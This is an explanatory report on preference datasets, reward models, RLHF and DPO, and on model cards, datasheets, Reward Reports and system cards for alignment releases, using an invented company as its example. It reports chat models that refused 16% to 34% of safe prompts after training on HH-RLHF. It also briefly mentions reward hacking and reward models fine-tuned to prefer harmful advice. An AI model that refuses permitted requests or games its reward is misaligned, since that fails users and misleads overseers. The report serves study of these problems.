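# Model cards, datasheets and ethics appendices for alignment datasets and models

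## Preference data and the models trained on it

AI developers publish model cards, datasheets and ethics appendices alongside a model or dataset to explain what it is for, how they made it and where it is likely to fail. Alignment releases are datasets of judgements about AI responses, and models that developers train on those judgements to behave as intended.

Most of the judgements take the form of preference data, which records which of two or more responses a judge preferred. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and they find this much easier than writing a good answer themselves. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives this as a main reason the data works so well, and credits training on preferences with much of ChatGPT's success.

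### From two responses to one record

To make a preference pair, a developer has a model write two responses to a prompt and shows both to a judge. The response the judge picks is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a typical screen, where participants see the two responses side by side, rate them on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and can add a note. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour, leaving 821 from 87 people. Some developers use an eight-step scale with no midpoint, so that the judge cannot declare a tie. Lambert notes that with either scale, training commonly keeps only which response was preferred.

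An invented record looks like this:

```
{
  "prompt":   "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a carpet stain.
               Is that allowed?",
  "chosen":   "It depends on your lease and on local law. Many places
               allow a deduction for damage but not for ordinary wear.
               Ask for an itemised bill.",
  "rejected": "Yes. If you damage the carpet, the deposit is gone."
}
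```

Common training software requires only these three columns. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for the training library TRL, defines a preference dataset by them, and the prompt column is optional if the text of both responses already includes the prompt.

"Chosen" means only that one response was ranked above another, and both may be right or both wrong. The datasets described here all use the same three columns, but their labels don't always come from a person comparing two machine-written texts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset as containing 385,000 preferences over pairs of comments written by Reddit users. A comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but still got a higher score. In the dataset behind *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment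 Data* (2026), experts wrote the accepted answer in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs, so "chosen" there mostly distinguishes an expert's text from a model's. In other datasets, an AI model judges the responses, which is known as AI feedback.

### From records to a chat model

The usual first use of the pairs is to train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

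P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores. P is the probability that a judge who sees both responses prefers A, and exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The second form shows that P depends only on the gap between the scores. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three.

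For each record, the training program uses the reward model's current scores to compute the probability of the recorded choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the other response, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over thousands of pairs.

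Only the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt matters, so a score means nothing by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So a 4 for an answer about tenancy law and a 2 for a recipe do not show that the legal answer was better, though someone who has just downloaded the reward model could easily assume they do.

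Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a chat model, in three steps.

1. The developer trains a language model on example answers until it responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text.
2. Judges compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the reward model on the results.
3. The chat model writes responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

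The third step penalises the chat model for drifting from its starting point. The quantity to maximise is the score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the drift. The developer sets β. Without this penalty, the chat model can start producing kinds of text that the reward model scores inaccurately, and get high scores for poor answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this recipe standard, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. By 2026, as Lambert describes, leading developers run many more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, so preference data is one ingredient among several.

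Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the quantity that the third step maximises. For any given scores, the best possible chat model has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

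r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + (a term that depends only on x)

where y is a response, π(y | x) is the probability that the chat model gives it, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores, so the awkward last term cancels. What remains is a penalty that the developer can compute straight from the preference pairs and the two models. Training lowers it by raising the probability of the chosen response, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. The original experiments stopped at models of 6 billion parameters, but developers later used the method or its variants on far larger ones, Meta's Llama 3 Instruct among them. A developer who trains this way has no stand-alone reward model to publish or to test. The judges' choices go directly into the chat model.

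### What developers release

This process produces four kinds of artefact, and a developer may publish any of them without the others. Preference datasets are the most obvious. Red-team conversations, transcripts in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, are often published with preference pairs. Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, put both in one public repository. Each red-team record there includes an arbitrary number for the person who made the attempt and shows whether that person came from Upwork or MTurk, two online marketplaces for paid work. Descriptive tags cover only a random sample of 1,000 attempts for two of the four types of model.

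Reward models were released later. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) criticized developers for rarely releasing them or evaluating them rigorously, although particular people's values enter the system through the reward model. More have been released since, and other researchers use them to judge responses. In an experiment in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for example, the released reward model Beaver provided the preference probabilities for pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Open-weight chat models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, are the last kind and the one most people encounter.

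As of November 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all the human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Released data also gets mixed. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs. About 50,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgements. The rest was in-house data, including pairs for which the developers had a stronger model write a deliberately bad response and a weaker model a good one, so that the label was settled before anybody compared anything. A larger public blend, RLHFlow, appears in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) with these parts:

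| Source | Pairs | Where the preference came from |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4's annotations |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | Annotated trees of reasoning steps |
| HH-RLHF (helpful part) | 115,396 | People comparing conversations |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 93,301 | Reddit users' votes |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | People's ratings on criteria such as coherence |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | Experts comparing safety and helpfulness |
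| Two Distilabel sets | 21,737 | GPT-4's annotations |

That makes nearly 800,000 pairs. A model trained on the blend meets one label, "chosen", which means seven somewhat different things.

### What the files leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for this missing information, meaning anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the model that learns from it. The clearest case is the judge's identity. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices. Most of these customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students.

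Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and get 1 unit of benefit from the other content and none from the grant information, while the remaining 20% get 10 units from the grant information and none from the other content. On average, the grant information is worth 2 units and the other content 0.8. But the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward-model training ranks responses by how often they win on average against the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. The chatbot therefore learns to leave out the grant information. The file doesn't reveal this problem, because it would show the same 80–20 split if every customer were well off and slightly undecided.

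A reader who has only the three columns also cannot tell what instructions the judges followed. Judges for the Community Alignment dataset had to follow their own opinion, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that other projects often give judges an external rubric. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues (2022, on the web as HackerNoon's *Helpful and harmless AI alignment training improves performance*) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, but workers on the red-team task picked the more harmful one, so a developer has to reverse the red-team picks before using them to train a harmless model.

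The purpose of the collection matters too, because preference pairs do not transfer perfectly from one model to another. Lambert reports that they work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A three-column record can omit the name of the model that wrote the responses, or of the one the developer hoped to improve.

Analysis can recover some of this information. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) presents a method that groups responses by topic and finds which traits the labels favour in each group, keeping only effects that point the same way in both halves of the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a spread of scores instead of a single one, and a wide spread reveals where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF conflict. These audits are useful, and a careful user should run something like them, but they can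 only recover what the labels reward, not the instruction sheet or who the judges were.

Some datasets include more columns. PRISM links each judgement to the background of the person who made it, though *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) calls such detail rare in public preference data. MultiPref gives four judgements for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Extra columns help only if the next user keeps them. *ResponseRank* (2025), in an experiment that imitates normal RLHF practice, drew one of the four MultiPref judgements at random for training and ignored ties, which made up 26% of the annotations. Anyone who receives only the processed data cannot tell whether the experts and the crowdworkers disagreed. Documentation is meant to record these facts, because the data format has no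 place for them and ordinary processing removes them.

From here on, this report uses an invented release as its example. A company publishes 20,000 English preference pairs judged by 60 contractors, along with a reward model and a chat model that it trained on them. The dataset's 60,000 text fields are all prompts or responses. If the contractors shared the work equally, each judged about 333 pairs, but the files do not show whether they did, and three fast workers could have supplied half the labels. A hospital that wants to build a patient helpline on the chat model can download the dataset and both models, but it has no way to learn whether any of the contractors knew any medicine, whether the company told them to reward caution or thoroughness, or whether anyone had patients in mind.

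## What model cards, datasheets and system cards ask for

The hospital in the example has questions about the preference pairs, the two models trained on them, and the company's own chat service. A different kind of document covers each of the three. In a datasheet, the people who made a dataset answer a standard list of questions about how they made it and how others may use it. A model card lists a trained model's uses, test results and limits. A system card describes a deployed product, meaning the model and the filters, instructions and other software the developer has put around it. A dataset card is whatever description appears on a dataset's page in a public repository, and it can be a complete datasheet or just a few lines.

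In March 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues circulated a draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, which borrowed the idea of a datasheet from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. That October, a team at Google proposed the model card as a companion to the datasheet.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a nine-section record of one to two pages with a trained model. The right-hand column below gives example entries for the invented company's chat model.

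| Section | What the developer supplies | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, training method, licence, contact | Version 1.0, trained with RLHF |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, uses out of scope | Drafting office email; no medical advice |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that could change performance, and which of them the developer tested | Age; fluency in English |
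| Metrics | Measures, reasons for choosing them, thresholds, uncertainty | Share of answers with a factual error |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | 2,000 questions from office workers |
| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise a minimum | The 20,000 pairs, with a link to their datasheet |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors combined | Error rate by age, by fluency and by both |
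| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms, mitigations | Users may take the model for a professional |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, further tests needed | No tests with patients |

The proposal centres on quantitative analyses, with results reported for each group separately and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain why with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that the company's hiring discriminated against Black women. The judges disagreed because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, even though the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

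The same thing can happen with a chat model. Suppose the company tests its model on 400 health questions, with 100 from each combination of age (older or younger) and English (fluent or limited). It finds four wrong answers in every group except older people with limited English, where it finds 16. By age alone, the error rate is 10% for older people and 4% for younger people, and grouping by fluency alone gives the same rates for limited and fluent English. Only the results for each combination show the 16% error rate, and a hospital helpline could expect many callers from that group.

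The paper includes two finished cards. One is for a smile detector, whose results showed that it too often labelled older men as smiling when they were not. The other is for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them toxic. The first version performed badly on text containing the words "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and the fifth was much more even. Mitchell and colleagues use the comparison to argue for an updated card with every release. I would expect that to matter even more for aligned models, 

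because a developer can change a chat model's behaviour with another round of preference training and leave its name alone.

Other parts of the format fit aligned models awkwardly. Mitchell and colleagues wrote mostly with classifiers in mind, which are right or wrong on each item, whereas a chat model's answer can be correct but also rude and too long. For systems that output a score, they suggest comparing the average and spread of the scores across groups. This could mislead readers if applied to a reward model, because reward scores are not comparable across different prompts. A lower average on nurses' questions than on lawyers' questions shows nothing about how the model treats nurses. Developers would do better to report how often the reward model agrees with human judges on each group's prompts.

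The weakest section covers training data, which is unfortunate for alignment releases. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the data may be proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement. In that case they ask only for basic details of how groups are distributed in it, plus anything else that would help readers guess at the model's biases. They acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and think it unlikely that cards will soon be standardised tightly enough to stop developers from misleading people. They also recommend outside audits and adversarial testing.

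### The datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* contains 50 questions, grouped into seven stages that follow the life of a dataset. This count excludes the invitation to add comments at the end of each stage.

1. Motivation (3 questions): why the creators made the dataset, who they are and who paid for it.
2. Composition (15): what one record contains, how many records there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what errors or noise they contain, and whether the content could offend or identify anyone. For red-team transcripts, the creators need to answer the question about offence with some care.
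3. Collection process (11): how and when the creators got the data, who did the work and for what pay, whether anyone reviewed the ethics, and whether the people concerned consented and can withdraw.
4. Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling (3): what the creators changed or removed, whether they kept the raw data, and whether their software is available. Dropped ties and merged votes belong here.
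5. Uses (5): what people have already done with the dataset, what else it could serve, and which tasks it should not serve.
6. Distribution (6): who will receive the dataset, when, and under what licence or legal restrictions.
7. Maintenance (7): who looks after the dataset, how they will announce corrections, and whether old versions will stay available.

Nine of the questions apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues interpret this broadly to include any dataset with text that people wrote, so preference data nearly always qualifies. It is harder to decide whose consent the questions are about. For a collection of photographs, they are about the consent of the people pictured. If the 60 contractors in the invented release both wrote the prompts and judged the responses, they are the workforce and also the people whose data the company is publishing. The company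 should then report what it paid them and what they agreed to.

Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets mainly to give users the information they need to choose a suitable dataset, and to get creators to reflect on what they are doing while they can still change it. To encourage this reflection, they oppose automating datasheets and tell creators to read the questions on composition and collection before gathering any data, and the questions on labelling before labelling it, and to write the answers afterwards. For example, a company that reads the questions about consent and raw data early can put a right to withdraw into its contracts and store contractors' individual votes before merging them, but a week before release it is too late to do either.

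"Datasheets for Datasets" includes an example datasheet for Pang and Lee's polarity dataset, a 2004 collection of film reviews. Gebru and colleagues wrote it after the dataset's release and had to mark some answers as unknown, even though they chose the dataset largely because its makers had documented it so well. They then tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, reworded those that encouraged yes-or-no answers, and moved the legal and ethical questions from a separate section into the relevant stages of the dataset lifecycle.

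"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that a datasheet always takes time and that companies will need to change their routines and incentives to make room for it. The format also suits fixed datasets better than ones that keep changing, which is a problem for a developer who collects new preference pairs every week.

A model card is less useful for prevention because the developer writes most of it after the model is finished. Outsiders can also partly replace a missing model card. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and measure its error rates, but they can't find out from a file of preference pairs how much the contractors earned.

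### Who documents the annotators

Mitchell and colleagues cover annotators in one sentence of their discussion of groups. They expect the documentation released with the dataset to state who annotated the data, what instructions the annotators received, what they were paid, and how much they agreed with one another. Putting these details there is sensible because one dataset can train dozens of models, and its makers should only have to describe their annotators once.

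According to the training data section of their toxicity card, the comments came from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, crowdworkers labelled them, and "toxic" meant a comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. The card omits who the crowdworkers were and how often they disagreed about what would make someone leave. This omission is consistent with the division of labour, but a reader who has only the card can't find that information. Similarly, the invented company could publish a flawless card for its chat model without a datasheet, and the hospital would learn nothing about the 60 contractors.

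Even a complete datasheet may leave out annotators' instructions, backgrounds and agreement with one another, because none of the 50 questions mentions them. A developer can report them under the general questions about labelling, validation and noise, but can also answer every question truthfully without doing so. For example, the question about who took part in data collection and what they were paid gives "students, crowdworkers, contractors" as examples, so "contractors, $18 an hour" is a full answer.

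Data statements fill part of this gap. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed them for language datasets, where a person's background affects how they write and how they judge other people's writing. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a data statement records the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the people who produced the text, and the same kinds of detail about the annotators. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding these questions to the datasheet for any language dataset, which would be a good default for preference data. A later questionnaire, CrowdWorkSheets, deals specifically with crowdsourced annotation.

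In *Data Cards* (2022), Pushkarna and colleagues propose a structured summary that teams adapt to their own datasets. Each card concentrates on facts that nobody could work out from the data alone. It also marks what the creators do not know, which helps readers tell an unanswered question from one that nobody thought to ask. Pushkarna and colleagues are more open to automation than Gebru and colleagues, provided that teams choose deliberately what to automate. Their evidence that the cards help is qualitative and anecdotal, from two case studies.

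### Reward Reports

Datasheets and model cards work best for finished datasets and models, but a company that trains a chat model on preferences usually releases it, watches what happens, collects more judgements and trains it again. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) designed a document for such systems in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. A Reward Report records what a developer is optimising a system for, and how that choice and the reasons for it change over time. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents it as the missing third document, because any machine learning task involves data, a model and something to optimise, and only the first two had documents of their own.

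Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why issuing a new model card with every update would not be enough. Successive updates can undo earlier work to prevent harm. Model cards have no place to record why the developer chose a learning method, what it expected from the method, or what evidence would change its mind. And people often use a model through an interface that stays the same while the developer replaces the model behind it.

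A Reward Report has six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and system maintenance. Several of its questions suit preference training especially well. Under optimisation intent, the developer lists the measures that make up the reward, then lists any it monitors but deliberately leaves out and explains why. It also describes known cases of reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way nobody wanted. Under implementation, the developer explains whether the reward combines several terms and, if so, how it set their weights. Standard RLHF combines at least two terms, the reward model's score and the drift penalty.

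The institutional interface section covers who has a stake in the system and how someone can contest what it does. In the maintenance section, the developer sets a schedule for revisiting the report, names events that would force an earlier revision, and keeps a changelog. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference from other machine learning documentation. It should record what the developer has learned from running the system as well as what they changed.

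Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could flag bad replies, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later versions. Meta had also published model cards, and the researchers worked with the designers to build a Reward Report from the available material. Building the report raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation.

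They also recommend that developers track how a system changes the world around it. If the hospital's helpline became popular, for example, patients might start describing their symptoms to doctors in the chat model's words, or put off coming in. A test on a fixed set of questions would not detect either change.

### System cards, from one feed to 319 pages

The term "system card" originally meant something more modest than it does now. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses data, including protected information. IBM's earlier FactSheets had a similar scope. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, they cover an AI service's intended use, performance, safety and security. Meta's first system card (2022) explained how Instagram ranks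 the posts in a user's feed. Meta warned that such cards would need continuous updates, and that one card might not suit every reader, because it is always testing new features on some of its users.

Developers of large chat models now use the name "system card" for long reports on testing and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9, 2026. A review titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* gives its length as 319 pages, about 160 times the upper limit that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind for a model card.

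This release also shows why a card for the model alone would not be enough. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, including classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity or biology and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. A card that described only the weights would be identical for both products and would leave out the difference that matters most to the public.

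The card has nine chapters. The alignment assessment takes up 119 pages and covers honesty, reckless actions and whether the model can tell it is being tested. Capabilities get 56 pages and the model's possible welfare gets 34. Much of this growth was probably unavoidable, since a model that writes code and operates a computer can fail in many more ways than a smile detector.

The three-page introduction includes a two-sentence section on crowd workers. Anthropic says that it hires workers through data platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and attack its models, and that it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe working practices. The section omits the number of workers, their countries, their pay rates and their instructions. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Anthropic's newer models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found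 no meaningful differences in the opening summary of training.

System cards have adopted changelogs, a feature that Gilbert and colleagues wanted. Anthropic's card opens with one that lists both small and more substantial corrections. Two days after publication, Anthropic rewrote its account of one safeguard because the safeguard itself had changed. Two weeks later, it corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a changelog, which records that six days after publication OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. These logs are shorter and less reflective than the ones Gilbert and colleagues describe, but readers can still see what the developer revised and when.

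Comparing models was one of the original purposes of model cards, and the extra length has made it harder. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each. Some developers concentrate on capabilities and others on safety, and two that report the same benchmark may have run it with different tools or settings.

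### Ten facts about the invented release

Suppose the invented company has all of these documents in front of it and ten facts to record.

| Fact | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The contractors earned $18 an hour | Datasheet, collection process |
| The company discarded 1,300 pairs that contractors had marked as ties | Datasheet, preprocessing |
| English is a second language for 45 of the 60 contractors | Data statement, annotator demographics |
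| The reward model agrees with the contractors on 76% of test pairs, but on only 61% of those about health | Reward model's card, quantitative analyses |
| The company rules out medical advice as a use | Chat model's card, intended use |
| During training, the company subtracted points from the score for long answers | Reward Report, implementation |
| The company's website blocks questions about overdoses, but the downloadable model has no such filter | System card |
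| Two contractors judged each of 2,000 pairs and agreed on 67% | No specific question; nearest is the datasheet's question about errors and noise |
| Three contractors supplied half the labels | No specific question; a data statement may give only the total of 60 |
| After 12,000 pairs, the company told contractors to reward thoroughness instead of caution | No specific question; nearest is the datasheet's request to describe any labelling |

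The company could reasonably record some of these facts twice. The length penalty would also fit under training methods in the chat model's card, and the datasheet should warn against medical uses as well.

The three facts that have no clear place in these documents all concern how people produced the labels. The hospital could discover the 61% by running its own tests and would soon notice the missing filter, but the change of instructions would be much harder to find. The first 12,000 pairs favour the cautious answer and the last 8,000 favour the thorough one. All 20,000 use the same label, "chosen", and the reward model learned from them as if the contractors had answered the same question throughout.

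## Intended use, and uses the developer rules out

The invented company rules out medical advice in the card for its chat model. A hospital could take this to mean that the model is bad at medicine, that nobody has checked whether it is, or that the company would object to the hospital using it for medical advice. The hospital could settle the first two possibilities by running its own tests, but those tests wouldn't show whether the company permits the use.

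Mitchell and colleagues divided the intended use section of a model card into three entries. Primary intended uses are the tasks the developer had in mind. Primary intended users are the people the developer had in mind, such as hobbyists or businesses, which helps readers guess what kinds of input the model can handle. Out-of-scope uses are those a reader might wrongly try because the model looks like some other technology or the new setting resembles the intended one. Warning labels on food and toys inspired this last entry. Where possible, the developer also recommends a more suitable model, so the card for a black-and-white image classifier might direct people with colour images to the same group's colour classifier.

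This kind of warning helps well-meaning readers avoid mistakes but does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

### Built for it, tested for it, allowed to do it

A statement about use can mean "we built it for this", "we tested it for this" or "you may not do that". The answers for the invented chat model vary independently:

| Use | Built for it? | Tested for it? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
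| Office email in English | Yes | Yes, with office workers' questions | Yes |
| Office email in Spanish | No | No | Yes |
| Answering patients' questions | No | No | The card advises against it |
| Writing phishing emails | No | No | Only binding terms could forbid it |

Developers often prohibit uses that a model would perform well, whereas an out-of-scope warning usually means that the model may fail. For example, a model that writes good office email will probably write good phishing email too. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) cites phishing as a misuse that technical safeguards cannot reasonably block, because the request can look identical to a harmless one.

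Cards often mix uses the model is not designed for with potential misuse. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has a single field for both. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), a study of how developers document generative models, reproduces a card with a section called "Misuse and Out-of-scope Use". The section first warns that the model is too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, then covers defamation and human rights violations. A doctor considering the model for a clinic therefore has to work out which warnings are about accuracy.

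*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that developers list uses as out of scope in open model cards for two reasons: they did not design the model for the situation, or they considered the stakes too high for AI. Some entries fit neither reason, such as the one in the card for Falcon 180B, an open-weight model, that rules out production use without an adequate assessment of risks. This entry sets a condition on every use and leaves the reader to decide what counts as adequate.

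How companies divide the work may contribute to the confusion. One developer interviewed for *Navigating Uncertainties* said that an ethics team helped write the section on bias, risks and limitations, and that developers wrote the rest themselves. The ethics team had also run its own red-team tests. This arrangement brings in expertise that model builders often lack, but knowledge of the model's intended uses and of its failures can end up in different teams.

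A developer can distinguish intended, untested and prohibited uses in one sentence and give a hospital the information it needs: "We built this model for office work, we have not tested it on patients' questions, and our licence prohibits using it for diagnosis."

### Anthropic's guidance for its red-team data

The red-team transcripts in Anthropic's HH-RLHF repository record 38,961 attempts to make a model behave badly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) includes a datasheet for the transcripts, but the datasheet does not describe the preference pairs in the same repository.

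The guidance on using Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts is unusually specific. Anthropic created them to analyse and address potential harms in language models, and released them for researchers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest using them to study successful attacks, partly automate red-teaming, and assess methods of reducing harm. They restrict the data to research and to building harmlessness classifiers, which score how harmful a text is, and rule out using it to train models that produce more harmful responses. They also warn against treating the transcripts as covering every possible harm.

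Even so, this guidance is hard to apply to a real product. Suppose the hospital trains a classifier on the transcripts to filter its helpline's answers. The datasheet permits building a harmlessness classifier, but running a helpline is not research, and the datasheet doesn't say whether the classifier itself has to serve research. The warning about coverage is more useful to the hospital. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) grouped the red-team prompts in HH-RLHF's preference pairs into ten main topics, which included theft, violence, drugs and offensive language but not medical advice. If the transcripts have a similar mix, a filter trained on them could reliably catch insults but miss an answer that gives the wrong dose.

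Ganguli and colleagues state in their datasheet that no one has already used the dataset for any task. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that Anthropic trained a harmlessness preference model on comparisons that crowdworkers made during these attacks. The datasheet answer may be literally correct, since the comparisons are separate from the released transcripts. But a reader who has only the datasheet would miss good evidence that this kind of data works for its stated purpose.

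Restrictions on a dataset also matter for every model trained on it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends that derivatives of data obtained for research be used only for research, and that a model's intended use match that of its training data. A commercial chat model trained on research-only data would conflict with both recommendations. If the model's card doesn't mention this, a developer who buys or downloads the model would have to trace its datasets to find out.

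### Training on the chosen answers alone

A developer who needs example answers may be tempted to take preference data, discard the rejected responses and train a model to imitate the chosen ones. The data's format doesn't prevent this. But this supervised training treats every chosen response as good, when it may only be better than the rejected one.

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 chosen responses, a random tenth of those in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or helpfully explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them because the other response was worse. The researchers labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares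 are uncertain, but a few doubtful labels could not explain a problem this large.

Supervised training on a harmful response teaches the model to copy it, but the same response can still be useful in a comparison, where the model learns that another response is even worse.

Forbidding all supervised training would be too broad, however, because it is often the first stage of direct preference optimisation. Chehbouni and colleagues followed this usual procedure, training three older models on the preferred responses for one pass through the data and then on the comparisons for two. With the full dataset, the models refused 44% to 62% of unsafe prompts, compared with under 2% after training on the helpfulness part alone. They also refused 16% to 34% of safe prompts. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's outputs, often in replies that claimed not to understand the question. The experiment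 did not separate the effects of the two stages, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from imitating the preferred responses. If the invented company wants to rule out supervised training on its pairs, it should state whether it means only training on the preferred responses alone or also using them in a first stage before preference training.

Other researchers have used HH-RLHF to compare training methods. Chehbouni and colleagues examined 100 influential papers that cite the original study and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data mainly as a benchmark for methods of learning preferences, or cited the study as background. The benchmark is a reasonable way to measure how well a method learns the recorded preferences. Its results are weaker evidence of safety, because the data gives equal weight to a prompt about alphabet soup and one about violent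 crime.

### A reward model as a filter or a judge

Reward scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. This makes a reward model unsuitable as a content filter that blocks every response scoring below some threshold, because a filter has to judge each response by itself.

Suppose the invented company's reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
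| A tenant's deposit | 4 | 2 |
| An accidental overdose | 1 | −1 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, so the company could truthfully report 100% accuracy on them. But no single threshold separates the good answers from the bad ones. Blocking the bad answer about the deposit requires a threshold above 2, which would also block the good answer about the overdose. A hospital that used the model as a filter with that threshold would withhold the overdose advice from a caller who needed it.

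Using the reward model to compare two chat models is easier to defend, as long as both answer the same prompts. But the comparison still reflects the contractors' preferences, and it inflates the score of a chat model trained against the same reward model.

Good results on general tests do not establish that a reward model is safe to use in either role. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences. Two fine-tuned versions of a Llama-based reward model then preferred harmful advice in 86.0% to 97.3% of test pairs from other domains. Their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points, and they still outscored an unaltered Qwen-based reward model. A model card that reported only the benchmark scores would make them look acceptable.

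*You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a reward model that scores several responses at once. Its ethics statement advises users to validate such models on their own domain before using them to filter content or train another model. This is sound advice, and it is more useful if the developer also lists the domains it has tested.

### When the intended use is almost anything

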